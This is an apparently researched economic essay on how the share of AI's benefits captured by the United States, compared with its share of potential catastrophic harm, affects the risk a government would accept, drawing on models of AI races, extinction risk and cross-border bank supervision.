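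Lower prices also pass gains in the wider economy on to foreigners. In the IMF model, AI makes services such as education and health care cheaper in the United States, and the dollar loses some inflation-adjusted value against other currencies. Foreigners then pay less for American exports, and Americans pay more for imports. The American share of the gain is somewhat below the 32% calculated from GDP when measured by what it can buy abroad.

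Foreign suppliers take little of the money today, but they could demand more if the United States tried to keep the gains for itself. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Japan makes roughly 90% of two groups of chemicals that chipmakers need, and that China dominates the mining and processing of rare earths. Even after TSMC's $165 billion investment in Arizona, the United States is likely to have only about 28% of leading-edge chip manufacturing by 2032. Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026) reports that countries making chips and servers have avoided the worst effects of tariffs and high energy prices, which suggests demand for their products partly protects them.

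Other countries can retaliate by taxing AI revenue, withholding supplies or buying from someone else. China has already used export controls on rare earths as leverage. France announced in early 2026 that its government would replace some Microsoft products and other American platforms with domestic ones, partly in response to the Trump administration's policies. Davidson, in *Tom Davidson's Shortform*, expects superintelligent AI to make the United States economically dominant by default, perhaps with 99% of world GDP. But he argues that countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have bargaining power now, because the United States needs their help to stay ahead of China.

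If the United States needs its allies to outgrow the rest of the world, it will probably have to share the gains with them. The United States, the European Union, Switzerland and other advanced economies together produce about 61% of world GDP, according to IMF figures. If this group grew until it produced nearly all of the world's output, and its members kept their present relative sizes, the United States would have about 41% of the total, far more than today but still less than half.

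## Does a smaller share make a country less willing to accept catastrophic risk?

A smaller share of AI's benefits should make a self-interested government more cautious if the share is smaller because its own residents gain less, but not if it is smaller only because foreigners gain more. If harm falls on countries in proportion to output, the United States would accept about as much catastrophic risk as the whole world would, assuming it captures 27% of the benefits, the middle estimate. If harm falls in proportion to population, it would accept about six times as much. The leakage of benefits across borders matters most when another country would build the same system anyway, because American users would then benefit whichever country led. Evidence from banking suggests that regulators respond to who gains and who loses, but nobody seems to have tested this for AI.

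### How much risk would a self-interested host accept?

Suppose a new AI system would bring the world a benefit B, with a probability p of causing a catastrophe that costs the world L. The host country receives the capture share, k, of the benefit and bears the harm share, h, of the loss. A government that cares only about its own residents goes ahead if:

kB > p × hL

The highest probability it accepts is therefore:

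p = kB ÷ (hL)

The world would accept a risk of up to B ÷ L. The host's limit is k ÷ h times that, so the host would accept more risk than the world would only if k is larger than h. If the two shares are equal, the host has the same limit as the world, however small the shares are.

For example, if B is $5 trillion and L is $100 trillion, the world accepts a risk of up to 5%. A host with 20% of the benefit and 10% of the harm accepts up to 10%, and a host with 10% of the benefit and 20% of the harm accepts up to 2.5%. If the catastrophe would also eliminate the benefit, the formula gives the odds instead of the probability, so the world's 5% becomes 4.8%, but the difference matters only for large risks.

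A country's share of the harm depends on the kind of catastrophe. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's people and 26.1% of its output, according to Statistics Times' *Countries by Projected GDP* (2025). Its share of the harm would be about 4.2% in a disaster that killed people everywhere at the same rate, and about 26.1% in one that shut down economic activity everywhere. An attack on American power grids would make the US share much higher, while a pandemic might hit countries with weak health systems hardest.

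The table shows the American limit as a multiple of the world's limit, using the earlier range for the capture share.

| American capture share | Harm in proportion to population | Harm in proportion to output |
|---|---|---|
| 18% (low) | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| 27% (middle) | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| 51% (high) | 12 | 2.0 |

In the $5 trillion example, with the middle capture share, the United States would accept a catastrophic risk of up to 32% if its share of the harm is based on population, or 5.2% if it is based on output. It would be more cautious than the world only with a low capture share and a harm share based on output.

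Moving the developers to a smaller country would lower the share of the value the host captures but make its choice worse for everyone else. A small host earns a lot from production relative to its size and bears little of the harm. By the earlier estimate, Britain would capture about 6% of the value if it hosted Anthropic and OpenAI. It has about 3% of world output and 0.8% of the world's people, so the highest risk it would accept is about twice the world's limit if harm is divided by output, or seven times if it is divided by population.

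### What would extinction cost the host?

If everyone dies, the host loses everything, whatever its share of the world's people or output. In the example above, L was fixed at $100 trillion, so a smaller harm share meant a smaller American loss. With extinction, the American loss is fixed instead. Counting foreign lives as equal to American ones raises the world's loss and lowers the American share of it, leaving the American loss unchanged. The choice between 4.2% and 26% then affects only the estimate of how much risk the world should accept.

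Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) uses a standard value of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old American. The American gain from current AI, about $289 billion a year in the middle estimate, is roughly $850 per resident. At $10 million per life, that gain justifies a yearly risk of death of about one in 12,000. If the United States captured the entire world gain of $1,087 billion, the justified risk would rise only to about one in 3,100. Justifying a 1% risk of extinction would therefore require much larger gains in the future.

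*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), a later paper by the same economist, applies this reasoning to safety spending. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per person. If the danger lies in the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be worthwhile, depending on how well the spending works. In most versions of the paper's model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even with no weight given to future generations. The United States now gains about 1% of its GDP from AI.

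### Which kinds of leakage lower the limit?

Leakage makes the United States more cautious only when it reduces what Americans gain. Suppose an AI system gives Americans $300 and foreigners $300. If foreigners find better uses for it and their gain rises to $900, the American capture share falls from 50% to 25%, but Americans still gain $300 and accept the same risk as before. If imitators instead take $100 of profit from Americans, the American gain falls to $200, and the most risk Americans would accept falls by a third.

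The earlier estimates of the capture share vary mostly because of larger foreign gains, not American losses. A low share in those estimates mostly means that the world gains more and should accept more risk. It is little evidence of how much risk the United States would accept.

Imitation lowers the maximum risk of catastrophe the United States would accept mainly when it takes customers from American developers. When imitation leads those developers to cut prices instead, American customers gain much of the profit the developers lose.

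### How the accepted risk depends on the size of the gain

The simple formula treats a gain twice as large as twice as good. Jones allows for the fact that extra income matters less to people who are already rich. In his first model, using AI for another year raises consumption by a fraction g and carries a probability δ of ending humanity. Using it is worthwhile as long as:

δ × v ≤ g

Here v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts these at about $250,000 and $40,000 in the United States, so v is about 6. If AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, the highest acceptable risk is about 1.7% a year at first. It falls over time because life becomes more valuable as people get richer.

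In this model, a country's share of the gain can determine whether it uses the AI at all. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1% a year and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being (log utility). Jones finds that society should use the AI for 40 years, at the end of which consumption would be 55 times as high and the overall chance of extinction would be one in three. If a country received only half of the growth, the most risk it would accept at the start would be 0.83% a year, so it would not use the AI at a risk of 1%.

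Many economists think extra consumption loses value faster than log utility implies. Jones measures this with a number called γ, which is 1 for log utility. When γ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling that even infinite consumption can't exceed. With γ at 2 and the same 1% risk, society would use the AI for only 4.5 years and accept a 4% chance of extinction.

Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction at the start. If humanity survives, growth rises permanently from 2% to 10% a year. The table extends his formula to different American capture shares. At 26%, which is the American share of world output, American growth also rises to 10%, so this row reproduces Jones's own results. In the other rows, the extra growth is proportional to the capture share.

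| American capture share | American growth with AI | Risk accepted, γ near 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 65% | 6.4% | 2.3% |
| 26% | 10% | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 13% | 6% | 22% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| 6.5% | 4% | 12% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

These figures are rough because they assume that growth rates last forever and that the United States keeps a fixed share of world output, which it couldn't do while growing faster or slower than everyone else. But they show that a smaller capture share lowers the limit on accepted risk less than proportionally. With γ at 2, cutting the share by three-quarters roughly halves the limit. Capturing the whole world's gain raises it only from 4.9% to 6.4%, and infinite consumption would raise it to 7.1%.

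Longer lives change the result far more than extra income does. If AI also halved the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, Jones's limit for γ = 2 would rise from 4.9% to 29%. Jones explains that longer life and the risk of extinction are "in the same units", so the benefit doesn't shrink as people get richer. With the lower death rate but only a quarter of the extra growth, the limit would still be 28%. If Americans can get the new medicines no matter who invents them, losing profits to foreigners would hardly make the country more cautious about AI itself.

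Jones made up the yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He points out that many people would consider the extinction risk worse, and that treating it as worse would lower the limits. His models leave out the option of waiting until AI is safer.

### If another country would build it anyway

The calculations so far compare having an AI system with not having it. If a rival would build a similar system, the host should compare leading with following:

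(k when leading − k when following) × B > (p when leading − p when following) × hL

The left side is much smaller than kB because most of the American gain doesn't depend on leading. In the middle estimate, American users gain about $254 billion a year after subtracting displaced workers' losses, and production brings in about $35 billion of rent and tax. If equally good foreign models were available at the same time and price, Americans would keep the $254 billion. Leading is then worth at most $35 billion a year, or 12% of the total, and probably less because Nvidia could sell chips to a foreign leader. At $10 million per life, $35 billion a year would justify accepting an extra risk of death of about one in 100,000 per year.

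The low prices and quick imitation that spread the benefits of American AI abroad would also bring benefits to Americans if another country led. Leakage therefore weakens the reward for racing in a way that the basic formula does not include.

The answer depends on whether Americans could still use the leading models if another country built them. That country could cut Americans off, as the US government briefly cut foreigners off from American models in June 2026. If it withheld its models completely, being behind would cost the United States the whole $289 billion a year, about eight times as much as losing only the production income.

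The right side of the comparison depends on whether holding back makes a catastrophe less likely. If the risk is the same whoever leads, the right side is zero, and any gain from leading justifies a race, however bad the catastrophe would be.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a model around this possibility. Two countries are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human intellectual work. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and creates value V, of which the follower receives a fraction S and the leader the rest. Otherwise each country loses D. A country prefers leading to following when V exceeds:

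I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π)

D doesn't appear because both countries suffer it. The leader can expect to come out ahead, however, only when V exceeds:

(I + (1 − π)D) ÷ ((1 − S)π)

Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region" because countries in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. The table shows an example in which deployment costs $1 trillion, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and each country loses $10 trillion if it isn't.

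| Follower's share of the value | Countries race when V exceeds | Leader expects to gain when V exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.25 trillion | $3.75 trillion |
| 25% | $2.5 trillion | $5 trillion |
| 40% | $6.25 trillion | $6.25 trillion |

If the follower gets a 40% share, the suicide region disappears. Tan expects the follower's share to be near zero and suggests a "windfall clause", an agreement to share the profits from AI. Other countries already get a lot of AI's value without any agreement, through cheap services and imitation. But benefits to third countries don't help here, since only the rival's own share affects its decision to race.

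Tan's result also depends on the assumption that holding back doesn't reduce the danger. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing means giving safety a lower priority than being first, which makes a catastrophe more likely. If so, a country that slows down may reduce the risk for itself and everyone else, and the size of the catastrophe matters again.

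A government's confidence in its own safety has the opposite effect. If the United States thinks its system has an 85% chance of being safe and its rival's has 80%, then by its own estimate, leading lowers the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by five percentage points and the expected loss by $0.5 trillion. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and attributes similar reasoning to the heads of several AI companies. The premium grows with the size of the catastrophe and doesn't depend on the capture share, so leakage can't reduce it.

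### Does sharing the gains calm a race?

Other models of AI races agree that countries take less risk when losing is less painful. In the earliest of them, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, n teams compete and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Their "enmity", e, measures how much worse it is for a team if another team succeeds. At e = 1 another team's success is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it is as good as the team's own success. If no team knows how capable any of them is, the chance of disaster is:

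1 − μ ÷ (en)

Here μ is how much ability matters compared with cutting corners, and the chance of disaster is zero if μ is greater than en, the enmity multiplied by the number of teams. With two teams and μ at 0.5, halving the enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 75% to 50%.

A smaller share is less reassuring when it results from imitation, because imitation also adds competitors. If the number of teams rises from two to five while the enmity between them halves, the chance of disaster rises from 75% to 80%. Leakage to users lowers the reward for winning without adding anyone to the race, so it should reduce the danger more than leakage to rival developers.

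Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* when two countries would stop developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They assume that a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. If a country wins safely, it gets a payoff of 1 and the other gets 1 − W. If there is a catastrophe, both lose C. W is the winner's advantage, which includes military power as well as economic gains and is smaller when benefits spread to the loser.

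For two equally capable countries with fairly little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give the following results.

| Winner's advantage (W) | C needed for each to pause if the other does | C needed to pause while the other races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (winner takes all) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.9 |

With a winner's advantage of 1, a mutual pause is stable only if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. With an advantage of 0.5, a pause can be stable even if the catastrophe is less than a third as bad. Trust still matters because a country needs a much stronger reason to pause alone.

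Jones's results suggest that extinction could easily be bad enough to make a country pause alone. With γ at 2, people would lose about 13 times as much by dying as they would gain from even infinite consumption. That exceeds 8.9, so either country would pause alone even if the winner took everything. With γ near 1, the ratio is far below 1 and both would race. The comparison also assumes that the loser of the race is no worse off than today, which a government that fears military domination would dispute.

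When one country leads, the country behind finds it harder to agree to a pause. Roussel and colleagues describe a case in which the leader would pause, but the follower keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. If leakage from the United States helps Chinese developers stay close, the United States has less to win, but a US pause would also give those developers a better chance of winning.

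### Why might governments behave differently?

A small share of a very large gain can still be worth a lot. If AI doubled world output, which is about $120 trillion a year, a country that captured 10% of the increase would gain $12 trillion a year. For the United States, that is about $35,000 per resident, or about 40 times the estimated gain from current AI. Growth in the total could easily outweigh a fall in the American share, although people would value each extra dollar less as they got richer.

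The people who profit from leading are also a small group with good reason to lobby. American users would receive most of their gains from AI whoever developed it, so they have little reason to campaign for American leadership. Developers, their investors and their suppliers could lose a great deal. If officials counted each dollar of producers' income as five, the reward for leading would rise from $35 billion to $175 billion a year. Foreign ownership can favour caution for the same reason, since foreign owners have fewer votes and usually fewer allies in government.

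Elections can also make politicians less cautious. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president's party wants to keep power at the next election, which favours short-term gains over the country's long-term interest. A catastrophe that might happen in ten years would fall in someone else's term, while an investment boom arrives immediately.

Governments also want military power, which is worth having only if rivals have less of it. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes states racing for technologies that would give them a sudden capability advantage over other states, and rivals that might attack to stop them. If a military lead is worth M to the host, the accepted risk becomes (kB + M) ÷ (hL). Cheap AI services for foreign consumers reduce k but leave M unchanged. Fast imitation reduces M, since a lead of a few months may be too short to use.

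Officials' beliefs about the capture share matter more than the true figure. In a 2017 speech quoted in *A Theory of International AI Coordination*, Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Officials who think this way will see little value going abroad, and evidence about foreign users' gains from chatbots is unlikely to change their minds.

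Some foreign beneficiaries would oppose American restraint. Taiwan has about 0.3% of the world's people and less than 1% of its output, but by the earlier estimates it receives $11 of every $100 spent on a new data centre. Taiwan and investors such as SoftBank would lose heavily from a pause. But foreigners as a whole have no special reason to favour risk, because they receive 73% of the benefits at the middle estimate and would bear 74% to 96% of the harm.

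Governments may also try to stop leakage. On the earlier figures, a ban on foreign use of American AI would reduce the American gain, and so the accepted risk, by only about 4%, even though the capture share would rise to nearly 100%. The ban could have a much worse effect on rivals, because a country that expects nothing from American AI has far more reason to build its own. In Roussel and colleagues' model, raising the winner's advantage from 0.5 to 1 makes a mutual pause much harder to sustain.

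### Do governments respond to capture at all?

The best evidence comes from banks. When a bank is close to failing, its supervisor can step in or let it carry on and hope for a recovery. Shareholders gain most if the bank recovers, while depositors and the wider economy lose if it fails. When a bank operates in several countries, some of those who gain and some of those who lose are foreigners. The domestic share of the gains corresponds closely to the capture share, and the domestic share of the losses to the harm share.

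Beck, Todorov and Wagner (2014), in *Supervising Cross-Border Banks*, predict that a supervisor who cares only about residents will be too lenient when a bank's deposits and loans are mostly foreign, and too strict when its shareholders are mostly foreign. If the foreign share of deposits, loans and equity is the same, the supervisor makes the right choice for the world, just as a host does when k equals h.

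They tested this on 55 banks in which governments intervened between 2007 and 2009. To measure how long supervisors waited, they used the price of insurance against the bank's default three days before the intervention. A higher price means the supervisor let the bank get into worse trouble. Consistent with the theory, and with other factors held constant, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of foreign ownership was associated with a price about 8% to 9% lower. The same increase in the foreign share of deposits or assets was associated with a price about 8% to 14% higher, which also fits the theory.

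Iceland is the clearest example. Its banks had collected deposits and made loans abroad on a huge scale, but nearly all their shareholders were Icelandic. Supervisors intervened late, and the three main banks had some of the highest default insurance prices in the data.

The study has limits as evidence about AI. The sample is small, and banks with many foreign shareholders may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Beck and colleagues accept that lobbying by domestic shareholders could make supervisors more lenient, and this could produce the same pattern even if no official weighed the national interest. Bank supervisors also don't have to worry that another country will win a race by letting its own banks take more risk.

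A similar test for AI would compare governments that differ in how much they gain from a developer but face the same danger. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most general AI models in the European Union's AI Act and proposed codes of conduct instead. The French and German positions fit the idea that governments with more to gain accept more risk, since France was home to the developer Mistral and Germany to Aleph Alpha. But Italy had no comparable company, and all three governments may simply have wanted to attract investment.

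Changes in ownership would offer a cleaner test. If a government's tolerance for risk depends on its country's share of the value, it should become stricter as foreigners buy more of the country's AI developers, all else equal. If the US government took 5% of OpenAI, researchers could see whether it then treated OpenAI more leniently than Anthropic. They could also compare the votes of members of Congress whose districts rely more or less on AI companies, ideally before and after a new data centre or office opened.

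DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 could provide another test of the formula, because it showed investors and officials that American developers' profits were less secure than they had thought. Officials who reasoned according to the formula should have become slightly more willing to slow down, but President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American companies to compete harder. One remark is weak evidence, but it suggests that a government can treat leakage as a reason to race.
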